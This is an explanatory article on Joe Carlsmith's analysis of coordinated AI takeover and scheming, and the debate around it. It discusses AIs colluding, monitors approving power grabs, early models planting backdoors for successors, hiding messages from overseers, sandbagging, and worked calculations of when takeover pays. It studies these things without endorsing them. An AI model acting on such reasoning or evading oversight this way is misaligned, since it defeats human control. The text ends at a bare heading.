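# Joe Carlsmith on AIs coordinating to take power, and the objection that takeover arguments make it too easy

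## What a coordinated AI takeover is, and why Carlsmith thinks one could become possible

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world and permanently disempower humans. In the classic accounts, a single system is so far ahead of everything else that it could take over alone. In other arguments, there are many capable AIs and none could take over alone, but several might do so together. People who make these arguments must also show that AIs that may come from different companies and have different goals would be both able and willing to cooperate against people. Critics hold that writers on takeover tend to assume this rather than show it.

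Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher with an Oxford doctorate, wrote his main essays on AI takeover in 2024 and 2025 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. At the end of October 2025 he left for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He still worked there in 2026, when he told a Yale audience that he had helped write Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*).

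### Power-seeking and decisive strategic advantage

In this debate, power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, freedom or influence in ways that an AI's developers and users did not intend. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith also counts survival, self-improvement and protection from modification as forms of power. The usual reason to expect power-seeking is that power helps with a very wide range of goals, so an AI that cares about outcomes far enough ahead has some instrumental reason to want it.

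A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a position from which an AI, or a set of AIs, would succeed at takeover if it tried. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in 2014 for an advantage large enough to bring complete world domination. Having a DSA doesn't mean that an AI would try to take over. Carlsmith admits that "would succeed" is a simplification, because any real attempt has some probability of success. There may therefore be no particular day on which an AI acquires a DSA. Instead, each successive system may be more likely to succeed than the last.

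Carlsmith's own definition of takeover is looser than the one above. In a comment on one of his essays, he counted any scenario in which AIs end up with most of the power and resources, even if humans keep a little and live well. He excludes AIs that descend directly from human minds, such as brain emulations. He calls a takeover "bad" if the AIs gain power through means such as violence or lawbreaking, or if the resulting future has very little value.

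### Four ways for humans to lose

The typology comes from Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). The phrase in the title is associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that developers must get the motives of the first really dangerous AI right, because a mistake would leave nobody alive to correct it. Carlsmith asks when, if ever, this first critical try would come, and ties it to the first time AIs hold a DSA. From then on, people can no longer rely on AIs being unable to take power, so they depend on what the AIs choose.

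He adds that people can still learn from failures that fall short of this. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's curse of oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) were later annoyed by that remark. One listed it among the replies that miss the point, and another said the issue is whether people learn *enough* beforehand, since nobody denies that they learn something. A defender answered that Carlsmith was not really discussing Yudkowsky's view. The 2024 essay does distinguish learning something from learning enough, and it treats the core worry as whether lower-stakes settings resemble the critical one closely enough to learn from.

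| Type of DSA | What must happen for humans to lose power | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over. It needs no help. | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | Every AI in some set tries to take over, and they work together. | Harder. People could avoid or delay it by relying less on AIs to restrain other AIs, or by preventing coordination |
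| Short-term correlation | Every AI in some set seeks power within a fairly short period, with or without coordination. | Harder still, because blocking coordination does not remove it |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a fairly long period. | Easier than the short-term case, because people have time to notice and correct each instance |

Carlsmith suggests that people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to take over on its own. Fast self-copying or self-improvement by one agent would make this hard. Keeping power spread out and continuing to improve defensive technology would help.

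The two correlation cases stretch the word "strategic", since the AIs share no strategy and could even be fighting one another. Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself across server farms in one country, and later an unrelated agent that has never heard of the first does the same in another. If this happens often enough, and people fail to contain it, humans end up disempowered although nobody conspired. The outcome depends mostly on timing, because six months between the two escapes gives people a chance to recover from the first, while a few days may not. A long-term correlation DSA would therefore be more worrying than a short-term one, since even loosely correlated misbehaviour would be fatal, but it is also easier to prevent.

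Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that many AIs would all start seeking power at the same moment without coordinating. A commenter doubted this because almost any external event could serve as a signal for AIs that were waiting for one. Carlsmith comes close to this point in the essay, noting that a war or a natural disaster could raise the odds of success for many AIs at once. The essay also quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who describes a shock of this kind setting off a cascade of failing automated systems that people can no longer reverse.

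Another commenter thought that focusing on DSAs starts the analysis too late. In this commenter's view, the most likely near-term failure is that growing AI capability gradually erodes meaningful human control, and any DSA would result from that loss of control.

### From AIs that restrain AIs to a coordination DSA

The measures that would prevent a unilateral DSA are what lead, on Carlsmith's argument, to a coordination DSA. In steps:

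1. If AI development continues unabated, developers at some point build an agent, call it A, that only other powerful AI agents can keep from having a DSA.
2. People therefore use agents B, C and D to restrain A. A superintelligent hacker (superintelligent meaning vastly more capable than humans across the board) may call for a superintelligent defender. An assistant whose work no human can follow may need an AI supervisor, and an army that runs on AI may need an opponent of the same kind.
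3. A, B, C and D now hold, between them, more power than anything that would oppose all four.
4. If they are also able to coordinate, they have a coordination DSA.

Step 3 is better supported than it may look. If only B, C and D keep A from having a DSA, they just have to stop resisting, not fight on A's side. Carlsmith's 2025 essay gives a mundane example, in which an AI assigned to monitor another approves behaviour that it can recognise as a grab for power.

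That leaves step 1 and the "if" in step 4. Carlsmith puts no number on step 1 but calls it likely overall, and likelier than a unilateral DSA. He lists several ways it might turn out false:

- Non-agentic AI systems, which do not plan and act toward goals of their own, might do some of the security work or oversight.
- Tools that are not AI at all might do some of it, where humans can verify that they work as intended.
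- Some settings may favour defence so heavily that a weaker defender can hold off a stronger attacker.
- Humans can contribute, including (in more exotic futures) enhanced humans and emulations of human brains.

In 2025 Carlsmith added AIs that care only about the short term. Looking for backdoors in code, or judging whether a proposed action is dangerous, does not seem to require long-term optimisation. None of this changed his view much, and in 2024 he described step 1 as "worryingly hard to avoid". That judgement does depend on development continuing unabated, however, and he later wrote an essay on the option of holding it back, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026).

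Carlsmith himself points out the gap in step 4. AIs that restrain one another may still be unable to coordinate. They might need, but lack, communication channels that nobody monitors or that nobody else can interpret. He calls research on how AIs coordinate neglected, and he thinks preventing coordination may be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman. He expects prevention to be difficult for highly superintelligent AIs, especially where they interact in settings that humans cannot understand. He concludes that some set of AIs will probably hold a coordination DSA eventually if development continues.

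The essay gives little support for that last step. Carlsmith suggests that superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate if they wanted to. In a footnote, he mentions a case for expecting such systems to avoid wasteful conflicts like war, but cautions that the AIs in question may not be smart enough or well enough placed to do so. Anyone who suspects that takeover arguments make coordination too easy can start with these passages.

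No one person could take over the world without other people's cooperation, but various groups of humans already have something like a coordination DSA, at least over individual countries. Carlsmith asks, without answering, how much we are calm about those groups because of their good motives and how much because of other factors, and whether those other factors would also apply to AIs. If we are calm mostly because large groups are hard to coordinate, then a coordination DSA would be less alarming than it sounds, unless AIs can coordinate much more easily than people can.

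### Global vulnerability conditions

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is the extreme case of what Carlsmith in 2025 called a "global vulnerability condition". Humanity is in this condition when its hold on power depends on the success of active efforts to restrict what AIs can do, on AIs with a real chance of gaining power choosing not to pursue it, or on some combination of the two. An AI behind excellent security still creates this condition if it would have a non-trivial chance of escaping and taking over without that security. The condition can therefore arise well before any AI has a DSA, and it can involve one AI, a group working together, or several acting independently.

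Carlsmith expects AI development to lead to such a condition by default. He is fairly hopeful that the world can avoid a lone superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, but he says this hope depends crucially on other powerful AIs existing, and their presence makes the group versions of the problem harder to avoid.

Even if humans are vulnerable to AIs, the AIs may not try to take over, and how easily they could succeed matters a great deal to whether they would. Carlsmith compares an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system for $10 million. She weighs a fifty-fifty chance of failure, a life on the run if she succeeds, her reluctance to lie and steal, and her contentment with her current job. An AI that could take over easily and by many different routes can ignore most of these considerations, because it is unlikely to fail and can probably find a route that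 avoids whatever it is unwilling to do. The same is true of a set of AIs that could easily coordinate. If success is possible but not easy, all the employee's considerations apply. Carlsmith has conceded in a comment that he then sees no very clean argument for expecting AIs to seek power, mostly a list of challenges that grows more worrying as takeover gets easier.

### Shared goals, deals and copies

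AIs could work together for two reasons. They may want the same long-term outcome, or nearly the same one. Or they may have different goals but make a deal because each expects to gain by its own standards. Partners to a deal must divide what they win, so each can expect less for its own goals than it would get from a victory it did not have to share.

Carlsmith thinks copies of a single model are more likely to share goals than other AIs are, but they won't necessarily do so. Each copy might want long-term power for itself and not for the others. He compares this to cloning a psychopathic egoist, where the clones have identical characters but each wants everything for himself. Two copies can therefore be equally untrustworthy and still have to bargain with each other like strangers. AIs from different companies are less likely to be untrustworthy together. If company A's AI needs help from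 company B's, and B trains its AIs by quite different methods, then B's may well remain loyal to its developers. This is less likely if the two companies use similar methods, and trustworthiness may also be somewhat correlated between one generation of a model and the next.

Carlsmith has changed how he decides whether copies of a model count as one AI or several. In 2024 he treated instances as one agent if they shared a lineage and worked toward the same impartially specified consequences, meaning consequences that do not depend on which instance benefits. A thousand such copies that could win together would then have a unilateral DSA. In 2025 he leaned tentatively toward counting every copy of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) as a separate AI, which would give the same thousand copies a coordination DSA. The newer rule is useful because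 it draws attention to practical obstacles to coordination. People can monitor messages between copies, for example, even when all the copies want the same thing.

### Joining a rebellion already under way

Carlsmith also describes a way AIs could cooperate without arranging anything beforehand, which monitoring their messages would do less to prevent. One AI visibly attempts to take power, and this changes the incentives of the others that notice. The attempt may disrupt institutions, giving the other AIs a better chance of taking power too. If humans catch and correct the first AI, the rest may be in a worse position than before, which gives them a reason to act now. And if the first AI seems likely to win, some of the others might join it to get a share of the power, forming a coalition without having discussed it.

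Carlsmith notes that this blurs the line between coordinated and uncoordinated takeover. It also makes step 4 above less reassuring, since the AIs don't strictly need secret channels. But the onlookers must already be willing to turn on humans, and they must judge whether the attempt will succeed, because an AI that joins a losing side reveals itself and gains nothing. Humans can also see a visible attempt, and would presumably start shutting systems down.

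### Can anyone know this by reasoning?

A commenter on the 2024 essay rejected its whole approach, arguing that predicting what AI agents will do from "pure reasoning", without careful study of existing models, is "basically doomed to failure". The commenter imagined telling someone fifty years ago that by 2024 everyone would carry an AI agent in their phone and rely on it for critical tasks such as finding the grocery store. That person, the commenter wrote, would probably have called it a dangerous system that could easily take control of the world. Yet the commenter said nobody worries that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, will "coordinate" to send us all the wrong way, because assistants do not work like that.

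A reply in the same thread noted that Siri cannot coordinate in any threatening way, but conceded that by the time AIs can coordinate well enough to disempower humanity, people may understand how they work well enough not to worry.

The objection is stronger against some parts of the argument than others. If only B, C and D were holding A back, and they stop, then A wins, which follows from the description of the case and needs no experiment. But whether actual AI agents can find a communication channel, rely on one another's offers or recognise a good moment to act is an empirical question. The 2024 essay offers careful definitions and Carlsmith's intuitions about this, but no data.

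## Whether an AI would help a later generation of AIs take power

The AIs that hold a coordination DSA all exist at the same time. But companies keep retraining and replacing their models, so an AI that wants power and is too weak to take it may be gone before any AI is strong enough. If it pursued what it wants openly now, its developers would probably notice and train the behaviour away. It could instead behave well and leave the takeover to a later AI, but it isn't obvious why it would, since the later AI may want something quite different.

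Carlsmith worked through this problem in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. An AI is scheming, in his sense, if it performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer that expects to escape by itself doesn't need successors. But if only later models will be able to escape, how early the trouble could start depends on what reasons earlier models have to help them. A model with such a reason might leave a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in its company's code years before any model is able to use it.

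### The goal-guarding story

The standard explanation of scheming is what Carlsmith calls the goal-guarding story. Training changes a model in whatever direction earns more reward. A model whose goal differs from what training rewards may score well anyway to try to keep training from changing that goal. For this to work, the goal has to survive the model's own training and then last until some model can escape or take over, which may be several generations later. The power gained at that point also has to be enough to justify the wait.

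Carlsmith thinks even the first of these isn't obvious. Training keeps pushing the model toward higher reward after it starts playing along with training, and by then the exact content of its goal doesn't affect its behavior, so the goal could drift.

His example for the second condition uses model names that were still hypothetical in 2023. In it, GPT-6 is somewhat above human level, and OpenAI controls it well enough that it will never escape. Its goal is to make "data structure X". OpenAI trains GPT-7 a year later and GPT-8 a year after that, and GPT-8 will be able to escape. Even if GPT-6 plays along in training and keeps its goal fully intact, that alone does nothing to make GPT-8 care about X. GPT-6 would have to influence GPT-7's goals, and GPT-7 would have to do the same to GPT-8. This is possible, because GPT-6 may well help train GPT-7, but it would need to know how to instil an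 interest in X, have the chance to do it, and evade monitoring.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is sceptical too. Its *Making deals with early schemers* points out that the company that trained the AI has just failed to give it the intended goals, so it is unclear why the AI would do better with its own successor, working in secret and with fewer chances to check the results. The AI may not even have had time to work out what it values. It could try to make the successor loyal to it, whatever its own values turn out to be, but that might be hard to do covertly. The objection is weaker if the company hands over more of the training, because an AI that runs the successor's entire training has much more room to shape its goals than one that only scores its answers.

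The third condition is about how good the eventual outcome would be for the AI that waited. Some models might be satisfied with a short spell of freedom on the internet, while others would need a full takeover. The attempt might also fail, and Carlsmith notes that this prospect can discourage an AI from planning one at all, as a secure prison discourages people from planning escapes. The AI may also be too impatient. If it only cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months, and no escape is possible for a year, it gains nothing by waiting. A successful takeover might also benefit mostly other AIs. Carlsmith imagines a model at a second-tier company that expects a general AI uprising in a few years. It could survive until then and take part, but so will many other AIs with different values, and it may end up with a small share or none.

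The AI has to weigh all this against what it could have now. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips (the stock example of a goal that is worthless to people), and which values each additional one equally, might give up a dozen today for a tiny chance of making 10^70 later. If its goal is only that at least one paperclip exists, it has little reason to give up the dozen. Carlsmith uses cases like this to argue that many takeover arguments move too quickly from "power would help with most goals" to "the AI will try to get power". Most people could do more of what they want with a billion dollars, but most don't try to start billion-dollar companies.

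He also suggests that waiting may require little of the AI, because training has probably shaped its other motives to fit what training rewards. Behaving well may therefore be close to what the AI would do anyway. Someone who enjoys making widgets and likes good performance reviews doesn't need a strong additional reason to keep making widgets. Carlsmith doesn't think his doubts refute the goal-guarding story, but he thinks they show that it depends on conditions that people often leave unstated.

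An invented example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose an AI can act openly now and get something it values at 5, after which its developers retrain it and its goals are lost. Full control of the world would be worth 100 to it, and a takeover two retrainings from now would succeed with probability 0.4. If its goals survive each retraining with probability 0.5, they survive both with probability 0.25. Waiting is then worth 0.25 × 0.4 × 100 = 10, so the AI does better to wait. If the chance of surviving each retraining is 0.3 instead, waiting is worth 0.09 × 0.4 × 100 = 3.6, and the AI does better to act now. The two options are equally good when that chance is about 0.35. With a third retraining, they would be equally good at 0.5.

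These numbers are only illustrative, but a fairly small change in one of them reverses the AI's decision. A takeover argument therefore needs more than the possibility that goals *could* survive training.

### A deal with an AI that does not exist yet

Even if GPT-6 cannot pass on its goal and GPT-8 will have an entirely different one, GPT-6 might still plant a backdoor for GPT-8 if it is confident that GPT-8 will reward it after taking over. GPT-6 might also keep pretending to be trustworthy, even with no hope of escaping, because people would be more careful with GPT-8 if they caught GPT-6 pretending.

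In the invented example, suppose the successor has other goals but hands over a tenth of its winnings with probability 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2, well short of 5. For the AI to break even, the successor would have to hand over a quarter at the same odds.

AIs that exist at the same time can at least try to negotiate. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants staples writes a commitment to share the proceeds of a takeover into its own code, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects the code and can verify the commitment. Carlsmith points out that with today's kind of neural network, the staple AI would have to be able to rewrite its own weights in the right way, and the paperclip AI would have to be able to find the commitment in them. The methods for reading weights this well would probably also have to have stayed hidden from people. He finds the first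 two assumptions quite strong for models that are only somewhat superhuman, though he adds that Yudkowsky usually has superintelligences in mind.

GPT-6 can't inspect GPT-8 at all, because nobody has built it yet. Yudkowsky's suggestion is that the two could cooperate anyway, through what people in this field call acausal coordination. Neither AI sends the other anything, and each acts on its understanding of how the other reasons:

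1. GPT-6 resolves to plant the backdoor only if it predicts that GPT-8 will repay it.
2. GPT-6 is good enough at predicting GPT-8 that the prediction depends on what GPT-8 would really do. If GPT-8 were going to keep everything, GPT-6 would have foreseen this and planted nothing.
3. GPT-8 comes into existence, perhaps finds the backdoor, and understands how GPT-6 reasoned.
4. GPT-8 uses the backdoor, takes over and repays GPT-6 by giving some power to its goals.

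The last step is strange because GPT-8 repays after it has already won. It never agreed to anything, and refusing to repay could not undo the backdoor. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause would therefore keep everything. Yudkowsky favours a different view, logical decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if it were settling the result of its reasoning everywhere that result matters, including in other agents' accurate predictions of it. On this view, GPT-8 repays because it would rather be an AI that repays and has a backdoor to use than one that doesn't repay and never had a backdoor.

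Carlsmith compares this to Parfit's Hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is stranded in the desert without money. A driver who is very good at reading people will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. In town he no longer needs her, so he may see no reason to pay. But if he were the sort of man who wouldn't pay, she would have left him in the desert.

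The driver, however, can see the man and ask him questions. GPT-6 can't do either with GPT-8, which doesn't exist yet. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an informal proposal that Redwood's essay cites, argues that a roughly human-level AI may have no idea which future AIs will take power, how developers will train them, or how being far more intelligent will change the way they make decisions. The proposal deliberately argues its case strongly to provoke disagreement, but this point is hard to answer. GPT-8 might well be able to reconstruct how a weaker predecessor reasoned, but step 2 requires the weaker AI to predict GPT-8 well enough that GPT-8 could not have gotten away with planning to cheat.

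Redwood Research disagrees with people who argue that an AI very good at colluding with copies of itself will also be good at acausal coordination. Two copies can often collude by settling on the same arbitrary signal, but acausal coordination also requires several difficult things unrelated to picking signals. Redwood mentions a variant in which the early AI cooperates with other early schemers that have different values but face the same decision, in the hope that its own choice is evidence about theirs. The AI would then not have to predict a superior mind, but it would have to accept what Redwood calls controversial and advanced philosophical assumptions.

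Carlsmith didn't try to estimate how feasible such coordination is. He thought it deserved serious attention, and that it would be a big problem if misaligned AIs with different goals could easily coordinate. He also thought Yudkowsky assumed too quickly that AIs could coordinate and would unite against humans despite humans' initial power. He suspected that much of Yudkowsky's view comes from imagining AIs vastly more capable than people. He called the acausal forms of coordination "fancy and speculative" and asked anyone whose worry about scheming depends on them to say so openly and argue for them. He remained cautious in a footnote to his February 2025 essay, writing that coordination through ordinary interaction is relatively straightforward, but that coordination with a future generation that has different values "raises its own distinctive questions".

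### Similar values by default

GPT-6 wouldn't need a deal if GPT-8 would pursue X without one. The two models have similar architectures and learn from similar data, so they might end up with similar goals even if GPT-6 has no influence on its successor. The goals wouldn't have to match exactly. GPT-6 would still do better by its own standards if GPT-8 took power, as long as GPT-8's goals were much closer to GPT-6's than people's goals are.

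Carlsmith finds this one of the most worrying alternatives to goal-guarding, and probably the least speculative. He expects GPT-6's values to be more like GPT-8's than like any given human's, and he expects the same of a model from another company that uses similar methods. But he also says that different training might make AIs' motives diverge more than human values do.

Redwood Research is less worried. AIs that each care mainly about themselves, like Carlsmith's cloned egoists, would have no shared goal to work for. Two misaligned AIs are also unlikely to have the same goal if many different goals would lead to good performance in training and each AI gets one of them more or less at random. Redwood adds that an AI may be unsure what it would value after reflection, and therefore unsure whether others would agree with it. A commenter objected that an AI could be unsure of its own values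 and still expect misaligned AIs to converge on similar ones after reflection.

Redwood also suggests that developers change major elements of training, such as the data, between one generation and the next. If both generations turned out misaligned, they would then be less likely to want the same thing, and the earlier one would have less reason to help the later one. Whether this works depends on how much differences in training make AIs' goals differ, which Carlsmith is unsure about.

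If an AI's successor will want the same thing anyway, the AI has a strong reason to hide mostly when its developers would react strongly to finding out. In the goal-guarding case, the AI loses everything later if it acts now. Here it benefits from a takeover whether or not it helped, so its reason to wait depends on how much waiting raises the chance of success. In the invented example, suppose that waiting quietly raises that chance from 0.38 to 0.4. That is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the AI should take the 5 and leave the rest to its successor. Now suppose that developers who caught this AI would learn enough to cut the successor's chance to 0.1. Keeping quiet would then be worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is more than the 5.

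In some versions, the similarity between the AIs' goals also depends on goal-guarding. Perhaps most models develop an interest in X early in training, but training removes it from all except those that start playing along. GPT-6 and GPT-8 would then share a goal only because each had guarded it, so the doubts about the goal-guarding story would apply here too.

### Loyalty to AIs as such

The remaining possibility is that an AI wants AIs to take over regardless of what they then do with the world. Such an AI could help later AIs without expecting them to repay it or share its goals. Carlsmith can imagine this happening, because people form loyalties around very broad similarities and it is easy to think of a moral outlook on which freeing AIs is good in itself.

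He doesn't find this very convincing. One of the strongest arguments for expecting scheming is that a wide range of ambitious, long-term goals would give an AI a reason to do it. That argument doesn't apply here, because this story requires AIs to happen to acquire one quite particular goal. He has the same objection to the idea that an AI would want a future version of "itself" to have power even if that version liked staples instead of paperclips. In both cases he warns against reading human psychology into AIs without explaining why they would share it. He makes a partial exception for the possibility that training actively pushes a model toward whatever motive makes it play along, since a peculiar motive would then be less surprising.

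Carlsmith thought that, together, the alternatives meant scheming could arise in more ways than the goal-guarding story alone suggests, but that most of them were individually more speculative than that story and applied to fewer goals. They also imply different behaviour. An AI that is guarding its goals has to keep its scores up, while one that is content for a successor to win, with or without the same goals, can do badly on purpose or start sabotaging things early. If it would help other AIs take over later, such an AI could even fake a misleading kind of misalignment so that developers never deploy any model with its goals, which a goal-guarder would not do.

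### One patient AI or several cooperating ones

Carlsmith's change of mind about how to count AIs matters more across generations than it does for copies running side by side. The rule in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* covers successors as well as copies, so an AI and a new AI it trains to pursue the same impartial goals count as a single agent. If GPT-6 passed its interest in X on to GPT-8, and GPT-8 could then take over without outside help, this would be a unilateral takeover by one agent that had waited two years. If GPT-8 just happened to want X, it's unclear whether the two would count as one agent, because the rule also requires a shared lineage, which Carlsmith hadn't defined precisely.

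Under the rule that Carlsmith leaned toward in 2025, the same plan involves at least three AIs and counts as coordination. The value of waiting in the invented example is 10 under either rule. But the older rule makes it easy to talk as though one agent carries on throughout, and to overlook that the plan has to get through two retrainings and could fail at either. If the AIs are counted separately, someone who predicts the takeover has to explain why GPT-7 would continue what GPT-6 began, and why GPT-8 would finish it.

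The choice also affects Carlsmith's hope that other AIs will restrain a lone superintelligence. He expects earlier generations to help, for example by improving cybersecurity and testing the systems that monitor it. In a footnote he concedes that these older AIs might sabotage that work on the superintelligence's behalf, perhaps before it exists. He says this would be coordinated power-seeking rather than a lone AI taking over, depending somewhat on how one counts. Under the 2024 rule, though, the older AIs would be the same agent as the superintelligence if they had passed their goals on to it.

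Another footnote in the 2025 essay raises the possibility that a superintelligence could keep improving only by training new AIs that are importantly not "itself". Like GPT-6, it would then need some reason to expect its successors to look after its goals.

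## Whether AIs would side with each other rather than with people

The objection that takeover arguments make coordination too easy applies to two assumptions, that AIs could coordinate without much difficulty and that they would rather coordinate with each other than with people. Either could be true without the other. AIs might be very good at coordinating and use that skill to work with people, or they might all want humans out of the way but be unable to organise it.

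Yudkowsky makes both claims in one item of his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He says the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". One reason he gives is that people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't take part in deals that require it. Even if that's right, it doesn't obviously rule out ordinary deals, in which people offer an AI something it wants and the AI accepts.

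### What an AI would weigh

Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best plan for seeking power, with the best thing it could do otherwise. How the AI chooses then depends on four attitudes:

- Satisfaction is how good the AI finds the non-rogue option.
- Ambition is how much it values the power it would have if the plan succeeded.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, such as lying or stealing.
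- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

The employee who thinks about hacking her company's payment system weighs the same things. Carlsmith gives no formula and doesn't assume that the AI strictly maximises expected value. For an AI that did, seeking power would be worthwhile if

p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction,

where p is the chance of success. People can therefore influence the choice without giving the AI perfect goals. They can lower p, or make ordinary work more attractive to the AI. Carlsmith thinks the field has concentrated too much on two extremes, AIs that people could trust with any amount of power and safeguards that would work however bad an AI's motives were. Human societies mix the two approaches, making crime difficult and also teaching children that it is wrong.

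### Why this coalition?

If a takeover requires several AIs, all of them must be willing to turn on people. For a coordinated takeover, Carlsmith says that one must also explain:

1. why the AIs are able to coordinate;
2. why it is in their interests, given that a deal between AIs with different values often leaves each of them with less;
3. why they choose this arrangement over others, such as lasting cooperation with a group of people who keep a meaningful share of power.

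Carlsmith compares this with a crowd that could steal everything a man called Bob owns. Ethics and the law are part of the reason the crowd doesn't do it. But its members would also have to organise themselves, each would get only a small share, and it isn't clear why they should pick Bob in particular. Carlsmith suggests imagining a crowd of psychopaths, which makes it easier to see that ethics isn't the only reason they leave Bob alone.

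AIs would have more reason to target humanity than to target Bob, because people own most of what an ambitious AI would want and can retrain it or shut it down. But their power also makes people useful partners, which is part of why Carlsmith thought in 2023 that Yudkowsky's picture reached its conclusion too quickly.

Carlsmith is asking for an explanation here. He doesn't say that none exists.

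An invented example shows how much the coalition's size and the AIs' goals can matter. Leaving inhibition aside, suppose control of the world is worth 100 to an AI, a failed attempt −50, and continued obedience 20.

| Who attempts the takeover | Chance of success | Expected value to each AI | Better than obeying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 0.9 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 | Yes |
| Four AIs with different goals and equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 50 = −12.5 | No |
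| Four AIs with shared goals | 0.5 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 | Yes, narrowly |

A human offer worth 30 would change the choice of the four AIs with shared goals, but not that of the single AI that expects 85. The four AIs with different goals would do better by rebelling than by obeying only if their chance of success were above about 0.93. With shared goals, that threshold falls to about 0.47.

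However, the AIs with shared goals would do better to refuse the offer of 30 once their chance of success rose above about 0.53, so people would have to keep raising the offer as the AIs grew stronger. The example also assumes that a quarter of the world is worth a quarter as much to an AI as all of it. An AI that could do nearly everything it wants with a small share would lose little by dividing the winnings, but people could also satisfy it by offering a small share.

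### Getting rich instead

The researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that AIs would want a takeover even if they could manage one. An AI that wants paperclips could fight for control of everything, or it could trade within the law, get very rich and buy paperclips. Fighting is wasteful and may fail. Barnett adds that human weakness would make a takeover less worthwhile as well as easier, since there is little benefit in defeating people who are no real threat. He expects AIs to go on trading and compromising under laws that descend from ours, with people keeping legal rights and perhaps a lot of wealth. When he outlined this argument, he put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10%.

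In July 2024, Barnett raised the same objection to an earlier version of Carlsmith's framework. One commenter thought he was denying that an AI could take over very easily. Barnett said he wasn't, and that a takeover could be easy and still irrational, because the AI might calculate that it would come out "negative one paperclip on net". Another commenter thought Barnett and Carlsmith were using the same model, in which an AI weighs the advantages and disadvantages of its options. Applied to the invented example, Barnett's objection is that 20 is far too low a value for lawful trade, the alternative to takeover. But lawful trade would have to be worth more than 85 to deter the single AI.

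Barnett also said the usual argument proves too much, because almost nobody shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. Carlsmith discussed something similar in his 2021 report on power-seeking. He noted that people have roughly the same capabilities as their peers and face social and legal constraints, but wrote that most would still cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

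Several people replied to Barnett's outline. One pointed out that the losses from a war on Earth might be negligible to an AI that could go on to build in space, even if rebuilding took fifty years. They added that people with armed force have often taken property from those without it. Humans might also remain an indirect threat, because they could build new AIs with other goals.

Another reply was that misaligned AIs that gain an edge may have to use it quickly, because they may expect to lose it soon if people can use powerful AI to make rapid progress on alignment. It is hard to transfer a lot of power peacefully in a few years, and governments might tax away whatever the AIs had earned. Barnett objected that this treats misaligned AIs as a single bloc, which he disputes. But he later agreed that the difficulty of a fast, peaceful transfer was a real problem, and called this argument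 significantly stronger than the others he had been answering. He favours flexible institutions and legal rights for AIs, so that AIs have fewer grievances in common.

### Could AIs trust each other?

Barnett accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people do. He expects this ability to grow gradually, and he expects people to hand over control while AIs are still only modestly better at it. On this view, flawless coordination is a problem for our smarter descendants to solve. One critic asked how he knew that those descendants could still solve it after the handover.

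In 2023 a user of the forum LessWrong asked why AIs should coordinate better with each other than with people, or better than people do among themselves. The user questioned the usual explanations. AIs might merge their goals, but they may not have explicit goals to merge. They might read each other's code, but with current systems this would be like two people studying each other's brain scans. Similar training might give AIs similar aims, but humans are even more alike.

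One reply was that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see the benefits of coordinating and be clever enough to overcome the obstacles, which nearly restates the assumption. A more specific reply was that the AIs could jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. A third asked the questioner to imagine billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann running on servers and deciding that they should be in charge. The questioner doubted that the copies would decide anything collectively, because cooperating even with a near-copy isn't trivial and most of them would probably end up working for some group of people.

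Similar training better explains why AIs might prefer each other to people, since their goals only have to be closer to each other's than to ours. But it doesn't explain how they would find each other, agree on a plan and keep to it.

Another critic argued that whatever lets AIs trust each other would also help people oversee them. In an essay on how AIs could defeat humanity, the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky had suggested that AIs might open their own email accounts and write to each other. The critic asked in response whether a person could then pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans, and whether overseers would see the mailboxes too. The critic added that a company would use every available tool for examining its own AI's thinking, while it is unclear why AIs with different owners would be transparent to each other. Karnofsky answered that this assumed powerful alignment techniques,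 which nobody should take for granted. The critic denied relying on them, and claimed only that how hard it is to build trust between AIs is related to how hard alignment is, so a story in which the first is easy and the second is hard is often unrealistic.

*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes how superintelligences could coordinate using methods that people can't. They might work out how to specify and verify their own goals, keep the method to themselves, and give people a convincing fake if they demanded it. They could also hide messages in slightly odd phrasing or programming idioms that only another superintelligence would notice. This is a good reply if the AIs are far more capable than we are. If they are closer to human level, the critic's point is harder to dismiss, because people could probably use many of the same methods.

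Even reliable promises can make matters worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that binding commitments would let AIs cooperate on condition that the other side is bound to do the same, but they would also let two AIs lock in demands that can't both be met.

### The comparison with European conquest

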